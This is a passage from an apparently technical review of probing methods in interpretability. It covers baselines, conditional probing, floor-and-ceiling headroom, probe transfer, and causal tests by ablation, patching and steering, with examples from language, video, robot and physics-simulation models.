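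(probe − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

This is the fraction by which the mean squared error falls. The two measures can make the same results look very different. The table applies both to the scores that Kneifl and colleagues reported for the video generator Wan 2.1 and to the scores for Wan 2.2 from *RigidBench*.

| Quantity and readout | Baseline | Baseline score | Probe score | Difference | Share of gap closed |
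|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, linear | Input | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 88% |
| Gravity, linear | Input | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 89% |
| Position, linear | Random weights | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 52% |
| Position, MLP | Random weights | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 48% |

The probes for speed and gravity remove almost the same fraction of the baseline's error, although the difference in score from the baseline is nearly five times larger for gravity. The network made speed more precisely readable, and it made gravity readable when it had barely been so in the baseline. For position, replacing the linear probe with an MLP shrinks the difference by two-thirds but hardly changes the fraction of error removed. Differences have to shrink as scores approach 1, so the smaller difference is weak evidence that training matters less to a nonlinear readout.

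The share has the opposite weakness, because it can make a tiny gain look large. If the baseline scores 0.99, a rise to 0.995 closes half the gap to 1, even if the difference would have reversed on another set of test videos. The formula also assumes that a score of 1 is possible, which is false when the input is too noisy to determine the quantity. A paper that reports either measure should also give both scores, so that readers can calculate the other measure.

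### One energy probe, four comparisons

In the oscillator example, the best linear regression on the inputs scores 0.037 for energy, and the best quadratic one scores 0.926. A linear probe could, hypothetically, score 0.95 on an untrained network and 0.97 on the trained one.

| Trained probe (0.97) compared with | Score | Difference | Share of gap closed | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
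| Linear baseline | 0.037 | 0.933 | 97% | Energy is much easier to read linearly from the activations than from the raw inputs |
| Quadratic baseline | 0.926 | 0.044 | 59% | The activations provide something that no quadratic formula of the inputs does |
| Untrained network | 0.95 | 0.020 | 40% | Training made energy easier to read linearly |
| Cubic baseline | 1 | −0.030 | – | No advantage over the exact formula |

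All four rows describe the same probe, so a paper could accurately report a gain of either 97% or 40%. Only the comparison with the untrained network measures the effect of training, and it shows the smallest positive difference. Before relying on that difference, the researcher should check that scores vary by much less than 0.02 across random initialisations.

The unexplained variance falls from 0.074 with the quadratic baseline to 0.05 with the untrained network and 0.03 with the trained one. The untrained network therefore accounts for more than half of the total gain over the quadratic baseline (0.024 of 0.044). In relative terms, the unexplained variance falls by 32% from the quadratic baseline to the untrained network, and training reduces the remainder by 40%. These percentages cannot be added because they have different denominators.

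### Adding the activations to the baseline

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can hide information that the activations add. Suppose a network's activations contain only the part of the energy that the quadratic baseline misses. A probe on them scores 0.074, which is 0.85 below the baseline, but a regression on the activations and the quadratic features together scores 1.

*Conditional probing*, introduced by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), measures this contribution. The researcher fits one regression on the baseline features and another on those features plus the activations, then subtracts the first score from the second. Here the gain is 0.074, the largest possible.

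With unlimited data, the conditional gain is never smaller than the plain difference. It lies between 0.044 and 0.074 for the imagined trained network, depending on which parts of the energy its probe gets wrong, and between 0.024 and 0.074 for the untrained network. The untrained network could therefore have the larger conditional gain, even though its probe score is lower.

Conditional probing changed how Hewitt and colleagues interpreted the layers of the language model ELMo. Their baseline was ELMo's initial word vectors, which do not depend on context. Measured by the plain difference, usable information about part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer above these vectors to 0.16 in the second, while the conditional gain fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. Most of the apparent loss in the second layer was information that the word vectors already supplied. In the 12-layer transformer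 RoBERTa, part-of-speech information also seemed to fade in the later layers, but again only the part already available from the word vectors faded. For sentiment and named entities, the conditional measure did not change the pattern across RoBERTa's layers.

A conditional gain does not show that the activations contain new information. For the five balls in the first section, a linear regression that predicts kinetic energy from velocity v scores 0. Adding v² raises the score to 1, even though v² is calculated from v. In *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information*, Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) prove that the same thing happens with linear classifiers, however much data they have.

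Liang and colleagues also tested how often a gain appears when the internal signals add no information. For six image-recognition transformers, they tried to predict whether each model's answer was correct, using its confidence and some of its internal signals. They drew artificial correctness labels using only the confidence, so the internal signals could not improve the predictions. Small neural network probes still showed a gain in 308 of 600 tests, while linear probes showed none.

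The false gains arose because the training software kept the version of each neural probe with the best accuracy, whereas the tests compared the probabilities that the probes assigned. Training therefore tended to stop too early for the baseline probes, which made the larger probes look better. Choosing each version by the probabilities it assigned removed all the false gains. But the corrected comparison missed a weak real signal in all 40 trials in which Liang and colleagues planted one. A permutation test that preserved the relation between the internal signals and the confidence detected it in 21 of them.

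A ridge probe's penalty can cause a problem similar to the one caused by early stopping. If 14 quadratic features share one penalty with thousands of activation components, a penalty strong enough for the activations may shrink the quadratic features too much and hide a real gain. Separate penalties for the two groups avoid this.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

None of these measures takes account of how much the full input reveals about the target. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe score between two reference points. Let T be the target, O a restricted set of simple inputs that the researcher chooses, and I the full input. Then

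floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T),

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T),

where Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target once O is known, and E is the average over examples. The floor and the ceiling are the highest R² that any predictor can reach from O and from I. The difference between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

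If the ceiling is 1, this is the share of the gap closed, as before.

These definitions allow any predictor, linear or not. Garg estimates the reference points, and most of the probe scores, with the best of several methods that include ridge regression, MLPs and boosted trees, so the resulting shares measure what a flexible readout can recover. To measure linear access, a researcher would use a linear probe but still estimate the ceiling with a flexible predictor, because a linear probe of the activations can easily score higher than a linear regression on the input, as the oscillator shows.

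Suppose a network has to infer an oscillating block's mass from its motion, and the target is the kinetic energy ½mv². If the restricted input is the velocity, with the same distributions as in the oscillator example, the floor is 0.889. If the motion determines the mass exactly, the ceiling is 1 and the headroom is 0.111.

- If all the masses lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the floor rises to 0.995. The energy hardly depends on the mass any more, so inferring it adds almost nothing. Garg calls this *weak target sensitivity*.
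- If the masses vary as before but the recording is too noisy to reveal them, the ceiling falls to 0.889. Garg calls this *weak identification*.

In both cases, a probe might score 0.88 and reveal nothing about whether the network can infer mass.

### A score that fell along with its ceiling

Garg tested the measure on small transformers trained to do meta-analysis, which combines several studies of one effect into a single estimate. For each of 32 studies, the model receives the reported effect and its sampling variance σᵢ², the variance due to the study's limited sample. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that the model does not receive. The ideal weight for a study is 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), and the target is the logarithm of the total weight.

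The floor uses only the sampling variances. The ceiling also uses the reported effects, because their scatter provides information about τ². Garg generated the data, and so could calculate both almost exactly.

The models then received noisier studies than those in their training data. Sampling variance made up 71% of a typical study's total variance, up from 31% in the original data. The table shows the results for the largest model.

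| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Probe | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe's score fell by more than a third, but the share of the headroom it recovered did not fall. The headroom shrank mostly because the ceiling dropped, so the main cause was weak identification. Garg concludes that the data had lost information and that the representation had not got worse.

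Conditional probing alone would have suggested the opposite. With linear regressions throughout, the gain from adding the activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 on the original data to 0.31 on the noisier data. The headroom fell from 0.62 to 0.33, so the gain was about 95% of it in both cases. That percentage depends on the linear ceiling, which is weaker than the exact one. Against the exact ceiling, the linear probe recovered about 73% of the headroom on the original data and 82% on the noisier data.

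The probe shows only that the total weight remained about as readable as the data allowed. The model still got worse at its task on the noisier data. Its squared error rose from 1.03 to 2.1 times that of an ideal estimator given τ², while giving every study equal weight would have resulted in roughly 1.4 times the ideal error.

### Estimating the ceiling

With real data, researchers have to estimate the ceiling. Garg did this for scGPT, a transformer trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells. A gene's measured activity varies between cells partly for biological reasons and partly because of differences in sequencing depth, the number of molecules the equipment reads from each cell. The target combines both sources of variation, much like the total weight in the meta-analysis, and the floor uses sequencing depth alone.

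| Dataset | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, one donor | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Blood cells, several donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Breast tumour | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Lung tumour | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

The probe scores for the two blood datasets differ by 0.24, but scGPT recovers about half the gap between floor and ceiling in both. Most of the difference in scores arises because sequencing depth alone predicts the target better in one dataset than in the other. Garg fitted the scGPT probes to only 64 principal components of the activations, while the floors and ceilings used all their features, so the estimates of how much of the gap scGPT recovers may be too low.

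Underestimating the ceiling has the opposite effect. Garg fine-tuned TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, to predict the HOMO–LUMO gap of molecules, then probed it for the energy of each orbital separately. The floor used general properties such as composition, rough shape and polarizability, and the ceiling added a detailed description of the distances between atoms.

| Orbital energy | Floor | Estimated ceiling | Probe | Share recovered | Share if the ceiling were 1 |
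|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOMO | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 69% | 27% |
| LUMO | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 82% | 31% |

The last column may be closer to the truth. The orbital energies were computed from each molecule's structure with a quantum-chemical method, so a description this detailed probably determines them almost completely. The ceilings of 0.63 and 0.69 would then mostly reflect how much the regressions could learn from a limited number of molecules. The estimated ceilings were close to the exact ones in the two simulations where Garg could compare them, but the targets in those simulations were much simpler functions of the input.

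The choice of restricted inputs mattered less here. Garg tried four sets, starting with composition and electric charge alone, and the share ranged from 69% to 71% for HOMO and from 82% to 86% for LUMO.

### Published probes of language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted ridge probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from the language model Llama-2's activation at the last token of the place's name. To measure how well spelling alone predicts the coordinates, Garg predicted them from counts of every two- to four-character sequence in each name.

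| Places | Spelling floor | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | Share recovered (7 / 70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% / 77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% / 75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% / 4% |

Spelling explains a surprising amount, but the probes clearly do better worldwide and in the United States. In New York, the smaller model scores below the floor, and the larger one falls within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Many names there include a borough or a number, so the published scores can't show that Llama-2 has a map of the city. The comparison slightly favors the floor, which could use nonlinear methods while the published probes were linear.

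These floors differ from the one in the meta-analysis, where O lacked information. Here, a name's spelling identifies the place about as well as the name does, but a regression has to learn geography from the probe's training examples, whereas Llama-2 learned it from vast amounts of text. The floor measures how much the regression can learn from those examples and would probably rise with more of them. Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which can only lower a positive share.

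Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used static word vectors as a different baseline for the same places. These vectors summarise which words tend to occur near each other, and each word has the same vector in every context. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 worldwide, similar to the spelling floor. Barenholtz then used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. These matched the 2.8-billion-parameter language model Pythia on coordinates, and the smaller Llama-2 on historical figures' year of death.

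Llama-2 clearly provides more than the spelling of a name, but it is much less clear that it provides more than associations between words. Such associations could place a town in the right country because its name tends to appear near that country's language and institutions. Barenholtz found that most of the language models' advantage over word vectors came from identifying the right country or century. Within a country or century, every representation ordered the items poorly.

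Garg's results for the board game Othello depend even more on the baseline. Players place discs and flip the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. A linear probe of Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on lists of moves, classified squares as black, white or empty with 74% accuracy. Compared with a floor of 62%, based only on the move number and the position of the square, the probe recovered 33% of the headroom. A better floor, which uses who placed each disc but ignores all flips, scored 80%, higher than the probe.

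When the target was instead whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, a linear probe was right 99% of the time, against a floor of 81%. Whether a disc is black or white depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot multiply the two. Othello-GPT had made the effect of the flips easy for a linear probe to read only when discs were labelled by whether they belonged to the player about to move, not by colour.

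Garg also examined probes that judge whether a statement is true. On statements comparing two numbers, a classifier based on wording alone was right 97% to 99% of the time, so a probe could add almost nothing. On several other sets of statements, the wording classifier did little better than chance.

The recovered share is unstable when the headroom is very small. Probes on the chat version of Llama-2 identified a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status with 91% to 98% accuracy, depending on the attribute and where in the conversation they were applied. The floor, set by a classifier given only the words of the conversation, was 92% to 98%. The recovered shares ranged from −117% to 27%, although no probe differed from its floor by more than about four percentage points. Garg therefore compares the accuracies directly. Language models had written these conversations by playing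 users with a given attribute, so the wording revealed the attribute. To find out whether Llama-2 infers such attributes, researchers would need conversations that reveal them less openly.

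## Whether the probe transfers and whether the model uses the quantity

Even if a probe clearly beats every baseline, it may fail on a different kind of data, and the model may never use the quantity that the probe predicts. To test transfer, researchers apply the probe to such data without refitting it. To test whether the model uses the quantity, they change the activations and see whether the output changes.

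### Applying the probe to new data

Suppose the activations hold the speed v of a 2 kg ball and nothing else. The ball's kinetic energy in joules is v². A researcher fits a linear probe for energy to balls that move at 1 to 3 metres per second. Over this range the curve v² is nearly straight, so the probe scores 0.98. On balls at 4 to 6 metres per second, the same probe scores −1.79, because its predictions follow a straight line while the energy curves away from it. If the activations had held energy itself, the probe would have scored 1 in both ranges. Two common checks would miss the problem, because the predictions for the fast balls still correlate with their energy at 0.999, and a new probe fitted to the fast balls would score 0.997.

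A probe's transfer can also be tested with changes other than a new range. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) calls a quantity *weakly decodable* if a probe predicts it on held-out examples that resemble the training data. The quantity is *strongly decodable* if the same probe, without refitting, also gives the right value after a deliberate change to an input that the quantity depends on.

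One study examined π0.5, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into robot movements. A linear probe on an early layer scored 0.95 at predicting the fraction of the task's time that remained. The probe's output hardly changed when the instruction named a different object, for example an apple instead of a pear, and the images stayed the same. The probe had therefore probably learned to predict progress from the images only.

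Next, they fitted a probe at a deeper layer and included altered instructions in its training data, labelled as no progress. This probe did respond to the change, but its R² on ordinary examples fell to 0.33. Its response is also a weaker test of transfer, because its training data already included such changes.

The correct label is also in doubt. When Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the robot on a fruit-picking task with an altered instruction, it reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The original probe's unchanged prediction therefore fairly described what the robot was doing, though not the instructed task. A test of strong decodability needs a target whose correct value after the change is beyond dispute. Physical simulations usually provide one, since a researcher can change a ball's speed, render the clip again and look up the new value.

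Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether depth probes transfer to longer and more deeply nested inputs. They trained small transformers on nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. The depth is the number of brackets still open after each symbol, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0. They fitted one probe to sequences of at most 64 symbols and tested it on sequences of at least 128, and fitted another to sequences at most four levels deep and tested it on sequences that reached at least eight.

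| Test sequences | R² for depth | Correlation | Typical error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probe's training data | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Longer | −2.20 | 0.18 | 4.8 |
| Deeper | −1.00 | 0.38 | 4.0 |

The transformers still closed at least 99.4% of widely separated bracket pairs correctly in all three cases. They had trained on sequences of up to 512 symbols and ten levels, so the long and deep sequences were new only to the probes. A change in average depth explains part of the fall in R², but a constant offset would not have lowered the correlation. The probes probably relied in part on features that correlate with depth only in short, shallow sequences.

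A probe can fail to transfer even if the information is still present. Fitting another probe to the new data shows whether the quantity is still linearly decodable there, perhaps along a different direction.

### Decodability and linear representation

Researchers often treat a successful probe as evidence that a network represents a quantity linearly. Kutluozen and colleagues argue that probe success is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. They define a strong form of linear representation, the *linear world model*, as

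h = Wz + μ + ε,

where z holds the quantities (rescaled to be uncorrelated and have a variance of 1), W is a fixed matrix, μ is the average activation, and ε is a remainder uncorrelated with z. The variance of ε must be small compared with that of Wz. Most of the variation in the activations then comes from the quantities. A probe has a much easier requirement to meet, because it needs only one weighted sum that matches its target, however little of the variation that sum accounts for. A sufficiently wide network with random weights can provide one.

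Probe success isn't necessary either, as a hypothetical spacecraft with ten thrusters shows. Only one thruster fires at a time, and the activation is a vector of just two numbers. Each thruster adds its thrust along its own direction in the plane, and the ten directions are 36° apart. The activation is an exact linear function of the ten thrusts, and its direction and length show which thruster is firing and how strongly. But if the thrusters fire equally often, with thrusts spread evenly from zero to a common maximum, the best linear probe for any one of them scores only 0.22, because its weighted sum also changes when other thrusters fire. Interpretability researchers call this packing of many quantities into fewer dimensions *superposition*.

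Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics:

- *Reverse predictivity* is the share of the activations' variance that a linear regression on the quantities explains. With r independent quantities, it can't exceed the share in the r largest principal components, which serves as its ceiling.
- *Spectral concentration* is the average R² with which the quantities predict those r leading components.
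- *Transfer* applies a probe fitted under one condition to another, such as a different drawing style.

In a simulation, networks with 1,024 features learned to output two coordinates. The linear readout scored 1.000 both with and without a strong penalty on the weights, and about 1 for an untrained network, so its score alone could not distinguish the three cases. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 with the penalty, 0.78 without it, and about 0.2 for the untrained network.

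The diagnostics separate the trained image transformer DINOv3 from its untrained copy more sharply than the probe does. The tuned probe scored 0.91 on the trained network and 0.66 on the untrained one, whereas reverse predictivity was 0.18 and 0.02. In one of the two drawing styles, those reverse predictivity values were 35% and 5% of the ceiling. The partial transfer between styles described earlier also depended on training. After the same rescaling, probes on the untrained network scored only 0.01 and 0.02.

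Reverse predictivity is less useful for judging how well a network represents one quantity. A small ball's speed may account for little of the variation in a video model's activations even if the model tracks it perfectly. Among three sizes of DINOv3, the larger networks had better probe scores but lower reverse predictivity. On two simpler image datasets, the untrained network had higher reverse predictivity than the trained one, because its activations varied along only a few directions. Transfer is the most relevant of the three diagnostics for reading out one quantity reliably.

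### Three ways to change an activation

Let u be the probe's weight vector w rescaled to length 1. The component of an activation h along the probe direction is u·h. Researchers usually change it in one of three ways:

- *Ablation* removes the variation along the direction by setting the component to its average: h′ = h − [u·(h − μ)]u.
- *Patching* replaces the component with its value from another input, the donor: h′ = h + (u·h_donor − u·h)u.
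- *Steering* adds a chosen amount a: h′ = h + au.

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the average activation is zero, and the donor's activation is (1, 3).

| | Activation | Component along u |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (4, 2) | 4 |
| After ablation | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |
| After patching | (3.4, 1.2) | 3 |
| After steering with a = 2 | (5.2, 3.6) | 6 |

In each case, the rest of the network then runs on the altered activation. Patching has the advantage that the new component occurs naturally in some input, although it may not occur together with the other components. Researchers can also patch a whole activation, or only the information one token position receives from another.

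Any large enough change to an activation can disturb the output, so the comparison should include random directions. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers language models from one language to another, scales its random vectors to the same length as the steering vector. If the lengths differed, the probe direction might have a larger effect only because the researcher made a larger change along it.

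Steering along a random direction can also change a model's output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) found that a single random direction lowered its main outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two steering strengths. The probe direction had a much larger effect at the lower strength, moving the outcome 23.7 points above the random condition when pushed one way and 17.8 points below it when pushed the other. Testing 99 random directions instead of one would also let a researcher estimate how often a random direction has an effect as large as the probe's.

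However, the probe's weight vector may not be the best direction for steering. Suppose one number in the activation holds a ball's apparent velocity on screen, which is its true velocity minus the camera's, and another holds the camera's velocity. A probe for the true velocity adds the two, so its weights are (1, 1). To raise the prediction by 2, steering along the probe direction adds 1 to each number. If the ball's true velocity were 2 higher and the camera's were the same, the apparent velocity would rise by 2 and the other number would not change. If later layers use only the apparent velocity, steering therefore has half the expected effect. It also raises the stored camera velocity, which should have stayed the same.

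Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found such a mismatch in three language models. They compared directions ranging from one that separates two classes of text well to the difference between the classes' average activations. They set the steering strength for each direction so that all had the same side effect on unrelated text. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between averages than the best direction for probing was. For a continuous quantity such as velocity, the counterpart of that difference is the vector of covariances between each activation component and the quantity. In the camera example, this vector points along the apparent velocity alone, provided the ball and the camera move independently.

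Steering along a probe direction sometimes works on physical quantities. Kneifl and colleagues used it to make balls roll right instead of left in three video generators, and steering in the opposite direction never had this effect.

### The base-digit study

In their arithmetic study, Darade and Thorat applied an input baseline, an untrained control and causal tests to the same networks. They chose arithmetic because the candidate steps are known exactly. They trained three ten-layer transformers from different random seeds and probed for every step of the textbook method, from B^D through the quotient N/B^D to the final digit.

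| Quantity | Token with the best score | Linear regression on N, B and D | Probe | Largest share of the untrained gap closed by training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 98% |
| N/B^D, exact or rounded down | D | 0.50 | 0.96 | 33% |
| Final digit | Output | 0.33 | 0.94 | 89% |

The probe scores suggest that the networks follow the textbook method, computing the quotient at the D token and passing it to the output. But the untrained control also scores high, which weakens this evidence.

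The probe scores may also be inflated. The examples came from only ten bases, so B^D took at most a few dozen different values, and the folds mixed examples with the same base and digit position. A probe with 384 weights could have learned many of those values individually. Keeping each base in a single fold would test this. Darade and Thorat did not try a polynomial baseline either.

The first causal test blocked the output positions from attending to the D token in some of the ten layers, numbered 0 to 9.

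| Layers blocked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| 0 | 99.8% |
| 0–1 | 73.1% |
| 0–2 | 55.9% |
| 4–9 | 99.8% |
| 2–9 | 91.0% |
| 1–9 | 35.1% |
| All | 32.1% |

Most of the D token's effect on the output passes through attention in the early layers. Probes decode the quotient best after layer 2, and attention can read that activation only from layer 3 onwards, but blocking attention to the D token in layers 4 to 9 makes almost no difference. The model could still be using the quotient, because probes also decoded it quite well from earlier layers.

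Patching tested directly what this route carries. It let the output positions read the D token from a donor prompt at every layer and left everything else unchanged. For example, the prompt N = 90, B = 16, D = 1 has the answer 5. With a donor in which N is 200, the quotient at the D token rises from 5.6 to 12.5. A network that used this quotient should answer 12, but the answer stays 5. With a donor in which D is 0, the answer becomes 10, the last digit of 90 in base 16. Only donors with a different D changed the answer, and they did so in 99.84% of cases. Patching layer 1 alone was enough in 68% of cases on average, with individual networks ranging from 43% to 81%.

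Darade and Thorat also searched for the attention connections that the networks need. Accuracy was still 93.4% with about 20% of the candidate connections left. Information about N, B and D reached the output positions mostly by separate routes, which suggests that the networks combine the three numbers, and perhaps compute a quotient, only at those positions.

Cases this clean will be rare in physics. A model of colliding particles could compute many intermediate quantities, and it may be impossible to change one in the input while holding the others fixed.

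### Energy in models that predict motion

*The Objective Decides* patched probe directions for conserved quantities, such as energy, in networks that predict the next state of a physical system. For each pair of states, it replaced the component along the probe direction with the donor's and ran the network for one step. Then it correlated the change in the output with the difference in the conserved quantity:

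τ = corr(Δg, Δφ),

where φ is the conserved quantity and g is a single number taken from the output. A τ near 1 means that the output follows the donor's value.

The study calculated τ for the network's own prediction and for a small new output layer, or *head*, trained to compute the conserved quantity (or an equivalent one) from the same frozen activations.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, next-state prediction | τ, new head |
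|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical oscillator | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

In Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters, a linear probe predicted the flow's kinetic energy with an R² of 0.916, but patching the probe direction had almost no consistent effect on the next-step prediction. This weak effect is plausible because the current velocities already determine the next ones, so the model can predict them without computing the energy as a separate quantity.

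The study concludes that the training objective determines whether a network uses a conserved quantity. But Poseidon-B did not change. A head trained to output kinetic energy has to rely on activations that predict kinetic energy, so a high τ is almost guaranteed. The high τ shows that the direction can drive an output, but not that Poseidon-B would start to use it under another objective.

A comparison of networks trained to simulate waves is better evidence about the effect of the training objective, because these networks were actually trained on different objectives. A linear probe for energy scored 0.13 on a network trained to predict the next state and 0.99 on one trained to output an energy-related target, so training affected whether the energy was linearly decodable.

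The near-zero values of τ could also have a simpler explanation, which is that positive and negative changes cancel. Suppose a network relies entirely on energy to set a pendulum's speed. If a donor has more energy, the network predicts a faster swing, so the predicted velocity rises when the pendulum swings right and falls when it swings left, because leftward velocities are negative. If both directions are equally common, these changes cancel and τ is 0, even though the network uses energy every time. *The Objective Decides* took g from one coordinate of the prediction, so this cancellation could partly explain its null results. Calculating the energy of the predicted state and checking whether it moves towards the donor's energy would avoid the problem.

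For quantities that are linear in the output, τ is misleading in the opposite way. Total momentum is a weighted sum of the predicted velocities, so a patch along its direction can shift the prediction for purely algebraic reasons. The study treats these cases separately. It reports a value of −1.02 for the momentum of two masses on a spring, which is presumably a slope, since a correlation can't be below −1.

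The study also argues that patching can predict failures on new data. Twelve networks all had a probe score of 1.00, but the six that relied on a shortcut were right only 14% of the time on new data, while the other six were always right. This is a good demonstration that networks with equal probe scores can behave very differently. The difference between the two values of τ had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy, but this adds little, since any measure that separates two tight groups will correlate strongly with their accuracy.

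### What a null intervention can miss

If changing activations along the probe direction does not change the output, the model may still use the quantity in another way. A test on pendulum networks in *The Objective Decides* shows that intervening on a single direction can badly underestimate this use. In these networks, a head computes an energy-related target, so the output must depend on energy.

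| Hidden units | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| τ from patching one direction | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With 64 units, τ is only 0.19. The study attributes the decline to redundancy, meaning that wider networks spread the energy over more directions and patching one leaves the others intact. It therefore treats its positive values of τ as lower bounds. The values near zero should be treated as lower bounds too, although patching 5 or 16 directions together on the pendulum also gave a null result.

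Video encoders show similar redundancy. Joseph and colleagues fitted a series of probes for direction of motion, each perpendicular to the earlier ones, and steered along them. They measured success with a separate probe fitted to other clips. Before steering, its predictions were on average 83° from the intended direction of motion. Steering along one to five probe directions left an error of more than 50°, while steering along about 20 reduced it to 12°. Someone who had tried only the best probe direction might have reported a failure. Because they measured success with a probe, the experiment shows how the encoder stores direction of motion but not whether the encoder's own predictions depend on it.

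A single ablation may leave much of the quantity behind. In the camera example, suppose the velocities of the ball and the camera are independent and have equal variance. Ablating the probe direction (1, 1) leaves a component proportional to the ball's velocity minus twice the camera's. A new probe can still predict the ball's velocity from this component with an R² of 0.20. If the camera's variance is a tenth of the ball's, the R² is 0.71. Researchers should therefore refit a probe after every ablation. If the new probe still scores high, a null result is weak evidence that the model doesn't use the quantity.

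Nonlinear encoding causes a related problem. A network that encodes a ball's velocity can square it whenever a computation requires the energy, so removing a direction that predicts energy won't stop the network from using energy. Ablating the velocity would, but it would also remove everything else that depends on velocity.

The effect of an intervention also depends on where it is made. In the bracket transformers, Sharma and colleagues blocked attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket. Accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with 1 point when they blocked a random connection. They also removed from the 64-dimensional activations the directions that a probe used to predict the distance between brackets in the sequence's nesting structure.

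| Dimensions removed | Fall in accuracy, probe directions (points) | Fall in accuracy, random directions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 49 |
| 16 | 32 | 63 |
| 32 | 46 | 75 |

Removing a few probe directions did less damage than removing random ones, and removing the depth direction had no effect. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the transformers don't need these directions in the residual stream. But they fitted the probes after the last layer. If they also ablated there, attention had already found the matching bracket by that point, and only its type still mattered.

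Another of their experiments supports this reading. When they removed the probe directions from the vectors that attention uses to match tokens, the share of attention on the correct opening bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89, from nearly 1. These directions seem to help attention find the bracket. But they report no control that removed random directions, and removing any 8 to 32 of the 64 dimensions could disrupt attention.

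The robot study has a similar gap. Bhardwaj and colleagues steered π0.5 along its progress direction at layer 0, by an amount equal to a fifth of the task. The robot's actions did not move towards those it would take later in the task. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress either. Since the steering had not altered the model's estimate of progress at those layers, it could hardly test whether the robot uses that estimate. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the result narrow because they tried only one direction, one layer and one strength.

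A positive control makes a null result more convincing. The researcher applies the same intervention to a quantity that the output must depend on, such as the ball's position in a model that predicts its next position. If the control intervention also has no effect, the method is too weak to support a conclusion about energy.

### Planetary orbits and adaptation to a new task

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test, without probing activations, what a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' next positions with an R² above 0.9999, but their baseline errors imply that repeating a planet's last position would score at least 0.998. The transformer's squared error was still about 6,000 times smaller than this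 baseline's.

Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, works as follows:

1. Choose a simple function of the true state (the relative positions, velocities and masses) and use it to label 100 examples.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the transformer on these examples, then record its predictions for new inputs.
3. Repeat this for 100 different functions.
4. Check whether inputs with similar states receive similar predictions, as they do from an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state.

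The transformer did poorly. It often made different predictions for nearly identical states and similar predictions for very different ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force, and again the predictions were poor. They searched for a formula that would describe the predicted force in each of five samples of solar systems. The search found a different formula for each sample, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when applied to an oracle's predictions. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. The formulas are good evidence that the predictions don't follow Newton's law. But they are weak evidence for five separate laws, because one fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and a search can easily return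 a different formula each time when no simple formula fits well.

A linear probe tests whether a fixed readout can predict the force from frozen activations. The inductive bias probe tests which functions the whole network tends to learn from limited data. Their results can differ, as in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, where a linear probe on a frozen orbit model predicted the force well but the fully fine-tuned model did not. Results also depend on the model's data and design. Liu and colleagues obtained almost perfect force probes by limiting their transformers to two past positions.

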